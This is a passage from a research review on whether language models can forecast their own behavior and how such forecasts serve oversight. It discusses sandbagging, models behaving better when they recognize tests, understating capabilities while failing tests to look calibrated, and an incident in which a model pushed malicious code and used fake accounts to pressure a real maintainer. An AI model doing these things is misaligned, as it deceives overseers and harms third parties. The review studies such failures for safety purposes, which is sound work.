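### How far the two results conflict

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, teaching a model to forecast its behavior changed that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar's training had no regularizer to limit the change, and the forecasts in *Introspective Coupling* also fit the old behavior better without one. Blandfort and Pawar also used low-rank adapters, so they trained a small set of added numbers instead of the whole network. In *Introspective Coupling*, training with adapters of this kind made forecasts fit the current behavior better only when the adapters were larger.

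The bigger difference is in what the models had to forecast. A model could predict its one-letter answer to an exam question by simulating itself, but it couldn't get a rate across a whole family of questions that way. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model such a rate only as a stored fact, which wouldn't update when the model's behavior changed. However, Llama's forecasts closely matched its new behavior, which is a reason to doubt that this explanation is complete.

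When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of single responses, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The success of *Introspective Coupling* with single prompts therefore gives little reason to expect forecasts of broader rates to stay accurate as the model changes. Training models to forecast rates with the regularizer would show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

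### Self-descriptions after harmful training

Training can also change a model's general tendencies, and the model's descriptions of itself sometimes reflect the change even when it wasn't trained to describe itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models called themselves "risk-seeking". According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, is enough to produce this kind of self-description.

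But *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the ability unreliable in models not specially trained for it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) point out in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that it is also much weaker when only a narrow trigger sets off the behavior.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions would change back when their behavior did. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful on unrelated topics too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

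At each stage, they measured the harmfulness of the models' responses to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any fine-tuning, the average measured harm was 0.07.

| Training data | Stage | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | After correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
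| Code | After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 model versions, measured and self-rated harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. But corrective training on trivia lowered self-rated harm much more than measured harm. The full-size model's measured harm fell to 0.18, so the two smaller models must still have averaged about 0.55. Their self-ratings would have made the correction look far more successful than it was.

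The two scores measure slightly different things, though. The harm score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. If a model responds harmfully to a prompt 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten responses will be harmful. A low self-rating could therefore fairly describe the model's typical response and still miss harm that users would encounter.

The models may also have described themselves as harmful without assessing their behavior. Vaugrante and colleagues note that the harmful training could have taught the self-description too. A model that has learned to give bad answers to most questions may give a bad answer to "Are you good or evil?" for the same reason. Its self-rating would then change with its behavior, but might not reveal a more specific problem.

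Fine-tuning can change a model's safety, even though most of it isn't meant to. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published. They compared each version's responses with the original model's on 1,523 safety test prompts, then asked the fine-tuned version whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

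Without adapters trained to report changes to the model, the Qwen models were right 12.9% of the time and the Gemma models 29.4% on the versions set aside for testing. Both did worse than random guessing, which would be right 33.3% of the time. Accuracy was much higher with the adapters.

Judging whether it has become riskier is harder for a model than rating its current harmfulness, because the comparison requires information about its behavior before training, which it may not have retained. A developer who has both versions could instead ask each about its present behavior and compare the answers, but this works only if both self-reports are accurate.

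### New settings and longer conversations

A model's behavior can change without further training, because the temperature, the instructions at the start of a conversation, the available tools and the amount of written reasoning can all affect it. Blandfort and Pawar state that their method assumes the same configuration of the model makes the forecast and produces the behavior.

Turning reasoning on can change whether a model gives a forecast and how closely its self-reports track its behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer a forecasting question about the forbidden-tool test with reasoning off, but answered it with reasoning on. Across tests, a little reasoning lowered the correlation between self-reports and behavior by 0.16 for Sonnet 5, barely changed it for GPT-5.5 and raised it by 0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A forecast collected with reasoning off may therefore not apply if customers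 use the model with reasoning on.

Earlier turns of a conversation also affect how a model behaves, as Jordan's experiment with harmless opening questions showed. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time at the start of a conversation and 60% of the time after 50 turns. If 80% of such requests come at the start and the rest after 50 turns, its overall refusal rate is 84%. If only 20% come at the start, the rate is 66%. So "How often would you refuse?" has no single correct answer unless it specifies when the request arrives.

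A tester can account for a change of setting by describing it in the question or including the earlier conversation, but only if the tester knows about the change. Blandfort and Pawar note that companies alter the models they host over time, so the same measurement may give a different result later.

### Forecasts that change the behavior

A forecast can also affect behavior if the model sees it before acting. Let q be the announced forecast and p(q) the behavior rate that follows the announcement. The forecast is accurate only if

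q = p(q)

A forecast q is called a fixed point if the behavior then occurs at that same rate, so that p(q) = q. Suppose a higher forecast makes the model less likely to do something, with p(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q. Setting q equal to 0.6 − 0.5q gives 1.5q = 0.6, so the only accurate forecast is 40%. If the model forecasts 60% instead, the rate falls to 30%.

Repeated correction would work in this case. Announcing 30% leads to a rate of 45%, announcing 45% leads to 37.5%, and the error halves each time. With p(q) = 0.9 − 1.25q, the accurate forecast is again 40%, but each correction increases the error. Announcing 50% leads to a rate of 27.5%, and announcing 27.5% leads to about 56%.

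Some models can't announce an accurate forecast, even with complete self-knowledge. Suppose a model acts exactly when the forecast is under 50%. Any forecast below 50% leads to a rate of 100%, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to a rate of 0%. This is possible only because the rate jumps at 50%. If the rate p(q) changes continuously with the forecast q, at least one forecast is accurate, because p(q) can't be below q when q is 0% or above q when q is 100%. For example, if the rate falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%, a forecast of 50% is accurate.

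A model that tries to be consistent with its own statements creates the opposite problem. If it always shows the behavior after forecasting 50% or more and never does after forecasting less, forecasts of 0% and 100% both come true. Their accuracy then shows that the model followed its forecast, but not what it would have done without one.

Measuring the behavior in a fresh context avoids these problems. The forecast q is not in the model's context when it acts, so p(q) is the same for every q, and that value is the only accurate forecast.

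Separate sessions help only if the forecast doesn't reach the model another way. An agent might find it in a document while working, or a developer might include it in training data. In Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiment, each model was trained on a record of its own rates, and Llama's behavior moved by 27 points even though the researchers tested it in new sessions.

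## Could a model misreport its behavior on purpose?

A language model could misreport its behavior on purpose, but no one has shown an ordinary model doing so when it forecasts a behavior rate. False denials are common, but ignorance and trained habits can explain most of the ones researchers have found. Current tests still can't rule out deliberate misreporting, because a model that understated a tendency and suppressed it during testing would pass them.

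### Four causes of a false denial

Suppose a model says it would never use a forbidden tool, then uses it in 40% of runs. It may lack information about its own tendency and be describing AI assistants in general. Training may have given it a habit of describing itself favorably, so that it says "I would never" regardless of the facts. It may be answering "0%" as a way of declining the question. Or it may be giving a number it has reason to think is false because the false number serves a goal, such as avoiding further training. Only this last case is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability or reporting a tendency as weaker than it is.

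These causes predict different results when researchers change the question, change the consequences of the answer or examine the model's activations.

| Cause | Generic, paired or indirect question | Changed consequences | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Reveals general knowledge at most | No effect | No better forecast |
| Favorable habit | Recovers a signal that the direct question loses | Little effect; wording matters more | May hold a better forecast |
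| Refusal | May get an answer where the direct question gets none | May change whether the model answers | May hold a better forecast |
| Strategy | May recover a signal, unless the model guards those answers too | Answer moves in the direction that serves the goal | Hold a better forecast, which the model doesn't state |

Open refusals are the easiest to identify because the tester can see that the answer is missing. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part. A false number is worse than a refusal because the tester may mistake it for a real answer.

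It is also hard to tell why a model gave a false number. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model can produce the same transcript whether it invents an answer, sincerely repeats a secondhand description of AI systems, or lies consistently.

### What indirect questions can reveal

One way to tell whether a model doesn't know how it would behave or is reluctant to say is to make an admission less incriminating. The list method described earlier does this by asking the model only how many of the listed behaviors it would do. In an invented example, a model reports an average of 1.8 behaviors from a list of four harmless ones and 2.1 when the list also includes blackmail. The difference implies a blackmail rate of 30%, although the model never admitted to blackmail.

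Blandfort and Pawar found an average correlation of zero with this method (95% interval −0.09 to 0.10), so it recovered little or nothing. This is evidence against the idea that models generally have accurate information about their tendencies and will report it once an admission is deniable. It is much weaker evidence against deliberate misreporting, because a model hiding a behavior could also leave it out of the count.

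Blandfort and Pawar also tried randomized response, another survey method. In its usual form, the respondent privately flips a coin and, depending on the result, either answers truthfully or says "yes" regardless, so no single "yes" is incriminating. If the true rate is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/2 + p/2, and the researcher can solve for p. Their version recovered a signal about sycophancy from only one model, with a correlation of 0.47 after they had used other data to learn whether to reverse the ranking. That signal came from how often the model chose the deniable answer, not from honest disclosure.

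Promising anonymity and asking questions in the third person did not reduce the denials. Prompts that pushed models toward answers above zero produced more admissions but made the forecasts worse at ranking situations. If the prompts had revealed hidden knowledge, the ranking should have improved.

Two other results fit habit and ignorance better than self-protection. On PropensityBench, the test with the forbidden tool, the six smaller models gave the same flat denial whichever of the six Blandfort and Pawar asked about by name. A model trying to protect itself would have no obvious reason to give that denial for the other five. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not under test, gave varied answers about the same named models, so the question doesn't force a denial.

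The researchers also subtracted each model's answer about AI agents in general from its answer about itself, and checked whether the difference correlated with how far the model's behavior departed from the other models' average. They were looking for self-knowledge, which would produce a positive correlation, but the check could also reveal selective concealment. A model that hid its worst tendencies would lower its answers most where it behaved worst, producing a negative correlation. The four versions of the check gave correlations between −0.03 and 0.05, none clearly different from zero. The check could still miss a model that denied everything equally.

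All of these methods change how embarrassing an admission seems, but a strategic model would respond to the consequences it predicts for itself, which the methods leave unchanged. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their checks can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. They also studied only inputs and outputs, so they couldn't test whether the models' internal states encoded a different forecast.

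### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model's answer can also be sincere but predict its behavior poorly. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack on the project caused no real-world harm.

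AISI replayed the incident in simulation and published the results in October 2026 (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In some sessions the model then continued the task for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. In others it answered direct questions about the situation.

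With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

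The researchers asked whether an attack would do harm, not whether the model would attack, so these answers were not self-forecasts. But someone who heard a model call an attack harmful would naturally expect it not to attack, and that expectation was wrong.

The models' written reasoning gives some clues to the cause. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 also often decided on weak grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every justification the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

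Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reasoned toward the conclusion that its approach was acceptable. They also suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Neither explanation requires the model to lie when questioned. If someone had asked Mythos 5 beforehand whether it would attack a real person, it might have said no because it failed to predict how it would behave in the middle of a task.

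### When a model controls both the forecast and the outcome

A strategic model could sandbag a forecast by understating a harmful tendency, perhaps so that its developer would release it without further training. It could also understate a dangerous capability, since a company or government may place fewer limits on a model that seems to lack it.

If a model understated its capability, a habit of describing itself favorably would be a less likely explanation, because that habit would raise its forecasts of success. The evidence so far on ordinary tasks points to inflated forecasts. Models overestimated their success at programming, and they forecast higher exam accuracy for themselves than for AI agents in general. These results don't rule out sandbagging on a few dangerous skills, where a model would have more reason to appear weak.

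The usual safeguard is to compare the forecast with measured behavior. This works if the model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use. Let f be the forecast, t the rate in the test and u the rate in use. The test measures the error |f − t|, but people relying on the forecast need to know |f − u|. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Forecast | Rate in test | Rate in use | Error in test | Error in use |
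|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest about a harmful tendency | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Understates the tendency only | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| Understates it and behaves well in tests | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| Understates a capability and fails tests to match | 20% | 20% | 90% | 0 | 70 |

Comparing a model's forecast with its behavior can reveal that it misreported its tendency if it behaves as usual, but a model that also changes its behavior to match the forecast will look perfectly calibrated. Collecting the forecast and the behavior in separate sessions doesn't prevent this, because a model disposed to deny the behavior when asked and avoid it when tested doesn't need to remember its forecast.

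A model that fails tasks deliberately could make its forecasts look better than an honest model's. If it chooses which tasks to fail, it can predict every outcome, which gives a Brier score of 0 and an AUROC of 1. The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected on difficult software tasks were little better than chance, so a model that forecast its failures on such tasks almost perfectly would be worth investigating.

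Research on detecting sandbagging mostly concerns performance on tasks. Researchers generally compare a model's performance under different conditions, try to bring out stronger performance through further training, or examine the model's activations. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of an auditing game, in which one team prepares models with a hidden property and another team tries to find it. The game evaluated ten detection methods. Its advantage is that the first team knows the right answer, but success at finding models prepared to underperform may not carry over to models that learned to underperform in ordinary training.

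### Evaluation awareness

A model can adjust its behavior for a test only if it recognizes the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is now common in frontier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

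A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting differently because of it. To check whether the two were connected in its behavioral audits, Anthropic had an investigator examine internal readouts from each transcript. A judge model then scored how strongly the readouts linked awareness of a test to what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the readouts tied awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In the same post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

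*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the size of the effect in a small experiment, using one task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. If the result holds, a forecast of 7% for Fable 5.2 would be correct with the added line but 27 points too low without it.

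Awareness of being tested can also make measured behavior worse. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets on the grounds that they were simulated. Opus 5.5 never attacked, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real rates of bad behavior are always higher than measured ones.

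Even without a plan to deceive, a model might be more careful when a situation looks artificial, as people often are when someone is watching. Whatever the reason, the test then no longer measures how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, so it isn't a reliable check on a forecast of that rate.

### How much a denial is worth

Even without knowing why models deny harmful tendencies, a tester can work out how much a denial should change their opinion. By Bayes' rule,

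odds of safety after the denial = odds before × P(denial | safe) / P(denial | unsafe)

Suppose 95% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones give a forecast of 0%. That forecast then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. It should raise a tester's estimate of the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 51.4%.

An admission is more informative than a denial. Only 5% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones give an answer other than "0%", so such an answer halves the odds that the model is safe, lowering the probability from 50% to 33%. Raising it from 50% to 95% would take about 55 independent denials. Asking one model 55 times doesn't produce independent denials, because its answers all come from the same disposition.

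On PropensityBench, safe and unsafe models all gave the same denial, so the ratio was 1. A tester who knew only that three of the twelve entries were safe would have given each a 25% chance of being safe both before and after hearing the denials.

To make denials informative, developers would have to make unsafe models deny less often. If safe models always said "0%" and unsafe models said it 90% of the time, the ratio of the safe models' rate to the unsafe models' rate would rise only to 1.11. If safe models said it 95% of the time and unsafe models only 10%, the ratio would be 9.5. Training all models to say "I would never" makes denials less informative, because it brings both rates close to 100%.

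The same reasoning applies to passing a safety test. If 99% of safe models pass, and 90% of unsafe ones recognize the test and pass, then a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only 1.1. A tester also can't multiply this ratio by the one from the model's denial, because an unsafe model that denies the behavior strategically is especially likely to suppress it in the test.

### Has any model done this?

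Ordinary models haven't been shown to misreport their rates strategically, partly because simpler explanations fit the evidence. A learned picture of AI assistants and a habit of favorable self-description together explain why models understate their harmful behavior, why they deny such behavior on behalf of other models, and why deniable questions failed to reveal anything. To misreport strategically, a model would also have to know its tendency well enough to hide it, and most experiments have found little such knowledge.

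Tests have also found less sandbagging than the strategic explanation would suggest. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but that there was not yet evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. The summary dates from January 2026, before the models with the strongest evaluation awareness were released.

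The opposing argument is that these tests would have given much the same results if some models had been misreporting, because a model that lied consistently would give the same answers as an ignorant one. The frontier models that never misbehaved may have been safe or may have recognized the test, so comparing their forecasts with their behavior can't show whether they misreported on purpose.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a less reliable way to detect deliberate misreporting than it once was. AISI found that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For previously tested models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Deciding to state a lower number is probably much easier than solving such a problem, so if a model's written reasoning contains no plan to misreport, that is only weak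 evidence that the model had no such plan.

To show that a model misreports its behavior on purpose, researchers would have to show that its forecast changes with the consequences it expects, while its activations support a more accurate forecast. Probes or adapters trained to elicit reports might provide that second forecast. Researchers could first test these methods on models trained to misreport a known rate, so that they can check the results. They would still need to measure ordinary models in situations that the models don't think are tests, and such situations are harder to build for the newest models.

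## What could self-forecasts add to the oversight of AI systems?

Self-forecasts could help testers decide where to test first, because that requires only a rough ranking of situations. They are a poor substitute for measurement, because models tend to understate their harmful behavior and testers can't correct a forecast about a situation that nobody can run. Where a developer can run the model, several other methods predict its behavior better. Even for ranking situations, asking a model about AI agents in general has so far worked as well as asking it about itself.

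### Three uses and the accuracy each needs

A developer could use a model's confidence in its forecasts to decide which cases to send to a person. Suppose a review costs $2 and an unnoticed wrong forecast costs $50. A review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 2/50, or 4%. This saves money only if the confidence ratings separate cases above 4% from cases below it. In Gondil's refusal study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's most confident forecasts were wrong 1.7% of the time and the rest about 20% of the time, so a person would need to review only the less confident ones. GPT-5.2's most confident forecasts were wrong about 10% of the time, so a person would have to review everything.

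Choosing where to test first requires only that forecasts and behavior rates tend to rise together. Suppose a tester has 100 situations and can afford 200 runs, enough for 10 runs in each of 20 situations. The rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and both rates and forecasts roughly follow bell curves. The 20 situations with the highest forecasts then lie, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above the mean forecast. If forecasts and rates have a correlation of r, the average rate in those 20 situations is

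20% + r × 1.4 × 10 points

The correlations in the table are the averages that Blandfort and Pawar measured. The other columns apply them to the invented example.

| Basis for choosing 20 situations | Correlation | Incidents in 200 runs | Share of the ten worst situations tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 40 | 20% |
| Self-forecast from a description | 0.04 | 41 | 22% |
| Self-forecast from the exact questions | 0.24 | 47 | 33% |
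| Generic-agent question, exact questions | 0.28 | 48 | 36% |
| Other models' measured rates | 0.53 | 55 | 54% |
| Perfect forecast | 1 | 68 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.24 is weak, but it lets the tester examine a third of the worst situations instead of a fifth. Only the ranking matters here, so it doesn't matter if all the forecasts are too low by the same amount. But the 0.24 is an average, and the correlation ranges from 0.06 on PropensityBench, the test with the forbidden tool, to 0.43 on exam accuracy. A tester who has the exact questions could also run them, so the forecast saves money only when runs are long or expensive. Paired comparisons have a correlation of 0.22, so they would do almost as well from descriptions alone.

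Finding more incidents doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of how common they are. Suppose a forecast flags a tenth of all conversations, and the model misbehaves in 0.5% of those and 0.05% of the rest. With 10,000 randomly chosen runs, a tester would expect about 10 incidents. Drawing half the runs from flagged conversations and half from the rest would raise that to about 27. To estimate the overall rate, the tester would then weight each group by its real share of conversations. The standard error would be about 32% of the overall rate with either sampling method. Because of the weighting, a bad forecast wastes runs but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the tester also samples conversations that the forecast didn't flag.

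Estimating a rate in a situation that nobody can run is the most demanding use of self-forecasts, because the forecast has to be close to the actual rate. Blandfort and Pawar found that when models had only a description, their forecasts were 19 points too low on average. Adding 19 points to every forecast wouldn't fix this, because the error varied so much between tests. The format of the question is also a problem for rare behavior. If a model is asked how often it would do something in 100 runs and answers in whole numbers, its answer can't distinguish a rate of 0.01% from a rate of 0.1%, which is the difference between 100 and 1,000 incidents over a million uses.

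### Replaying past conversations

A developer that can run a new model before release can measure the model's behavior on realistic prompts instead of asking the model to predict it. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation. It takes conversations that users had with an older model, removes the last response, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for each kind of misbehavior, and OpenAI uses the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in each way after release.

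In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. Predictions based on a set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, were correct in 7.

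The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation software and the live system. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

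For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's was nearly as good as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. Its advantage was in the categories where a developer most needs a warning, those where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate in 8 of those 11.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When asked to judge whether conversations came from an evaluation, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations. This reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test.

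Agents are harder to simulate because their behavior depends on files, websites and other tools. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be too risky, so Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, and records of earlier tool calls, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

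The method needs past conversations that resemble future ones, and usually only the developer has them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. But Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents as for the others.

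OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the resulting bias, as in the weighting example above. A self-forecast could help choose which conversations to oversample, though they don't propose this.

### Extrapolating to rare behavior

Another approach estimates rare behavior from how close a model comes to it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each of several hundred requests would produce a harmful response. Even when no response is harmful, some requests are more likely than others to produce one. The paper used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability among many more requests.

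Let p be the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest of n requests. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln p falls as a power of n, a pattern that statistical theory predicts for the extremes of many distributions. For example, if −ln p were 16 for the riskiest of 100 requests and 8 for the riskiest of 1,000, each tenfold increase in n would halve −ln p.

| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest | Probability of harm |
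|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |

A developer who tried 1,000 requests once each would probably see nothing wrong, but the forecast suggests that a much larger release would include a request that often gets a harmful answer. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but doesn't count other wordings of the same information.

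Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a test budget on many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts led them to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better in most cases. When the two options differed in risk by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. So forecasts that are often wrong can still help to direct testing, particularly when the options differ greatly in risk.

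This kind of extrapolation assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. People who try to misuse a model will adapt their requests, and Jones and colleagues didn't test how accurate the forecasts are when that happens.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the rate of rare harmful responses more directly. It creates an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful responses often, samples from that version, and weights each response by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe version. For example, a response with a probability of 0.001% in the original and 20% in the unsafe version gets a weight of 0.00005. The weighted total estimates the original model's rate of harmful responses without having to sample any from the original. Such estimates still depend on the assumed prompts. *Quantifying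 Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the risk of extreme resource use in 12 models and found that it varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

### Reading activations and reasoning

A developer with access to a model's activations can sometimes predict a response before the model writes its first word. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) did this by training probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt. Despite the paper's title, the forecast comes from the probes, not from anything the model says about itself.

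Ashok and May used the probe's predictions only when its confidence was above a threshold. They chose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of its predictions on a separate set of examples were right. In a set of harmful and harmless requests, the probe gave a confident forecast of whether the model would decline to answer for 83% of prompts, and was right more than 90% of the time. On two sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, it gave a confident forecast for only 44% and 15% of prompts. A later version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* describes an early-warning system built on such probes that cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by 91%.

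Fewer than 1,000 labeled examples were often enough to train a probe. But the probes did worse on prompts that led to long responses, and they couldn't predict whether an answer would be correct, since that depends on knowledge the model may lack. Self-forecasts have the same two weaknesses, so some of their errors may occur because the model lacks the necessary information before it starts writing, not just because it fails to report information it has.

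For models that reason at length, a finished run contains clues about other runs. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a copy of the target model to read one prompt with the target's reasoning and answer. One version of this forecaster predicted how often the target would give the same answer again. Another predicted how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. For training data, they ran the target 10 times on every original prompt and, for the second task, 10 times on every edited one.

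With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B as the target, the forecaster's predictions of repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured results. Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same text without this training, reached 0.27. For the effects of removing text, the forecaster reached 0.65 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.52. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power that the researchers estimated for the large models.

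Levy and colleagues also asked their main target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to read its own reasoning and make the same predictions. It did substantially worse than both the trained forecaster and the large outside models. The forecaster started as a copy of OLMo, so its advantage over OLMo came from training, not size. Producing the reasoning didn't enable OLMo to use the clues in it.

The trained forecasters did much worse on new kinds of task. Without further training, their correlations for repeated answers on three held-out data sets were 0.24, 0.12 and roughly zero. Up to about 600 steps of extra training raised these to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44. A developer would therefore need new reruns for each kind of task, which is a problem if the task is too expensive or dangerous to run.

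### Where a self-forecast needs less

| Method | Access to the target model | Other requirements | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-forecast | Ordinary questions and answers | A description of the situation | Any behavior that the question describes |
| Deployment simulation | Many runs | Past or public conversations | Rates above about 1 in 200,000 messages |
| Extrapolation from the riskiest requests | Token probabilities or many repeated runs | Requests like those expected after release | The highest risk among many more requests |
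| Activation probe | Activations, and runs for training | Often fewer than 1,000 labeled examples | The outcome of the next response |
| Forecaster trained on reasoning | Weights, reruns for training, one finished run | New training for new kinds of task | Repeated answers and effects of removing text |

A self-forecast has an advantage when a tester has only ordinary chat access, has no past conversations, or is considering a situation that has been described but not yet created. For example, a bank could describe a planned payment tool to a model and ask how often the model would exceed its spending authority. All the other methods in the table would first need at least a simulated version of the tool.

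The generic-agent question needs even less, because the bank could give the same description to any capable model. A similar model's measured behavior is more informative but harder to get. The bank can get it when an older model already works in the setting and the new one hasn't been released, but not when the tool doesn't exist for any model yet.

### Adapters that report hidden behavior

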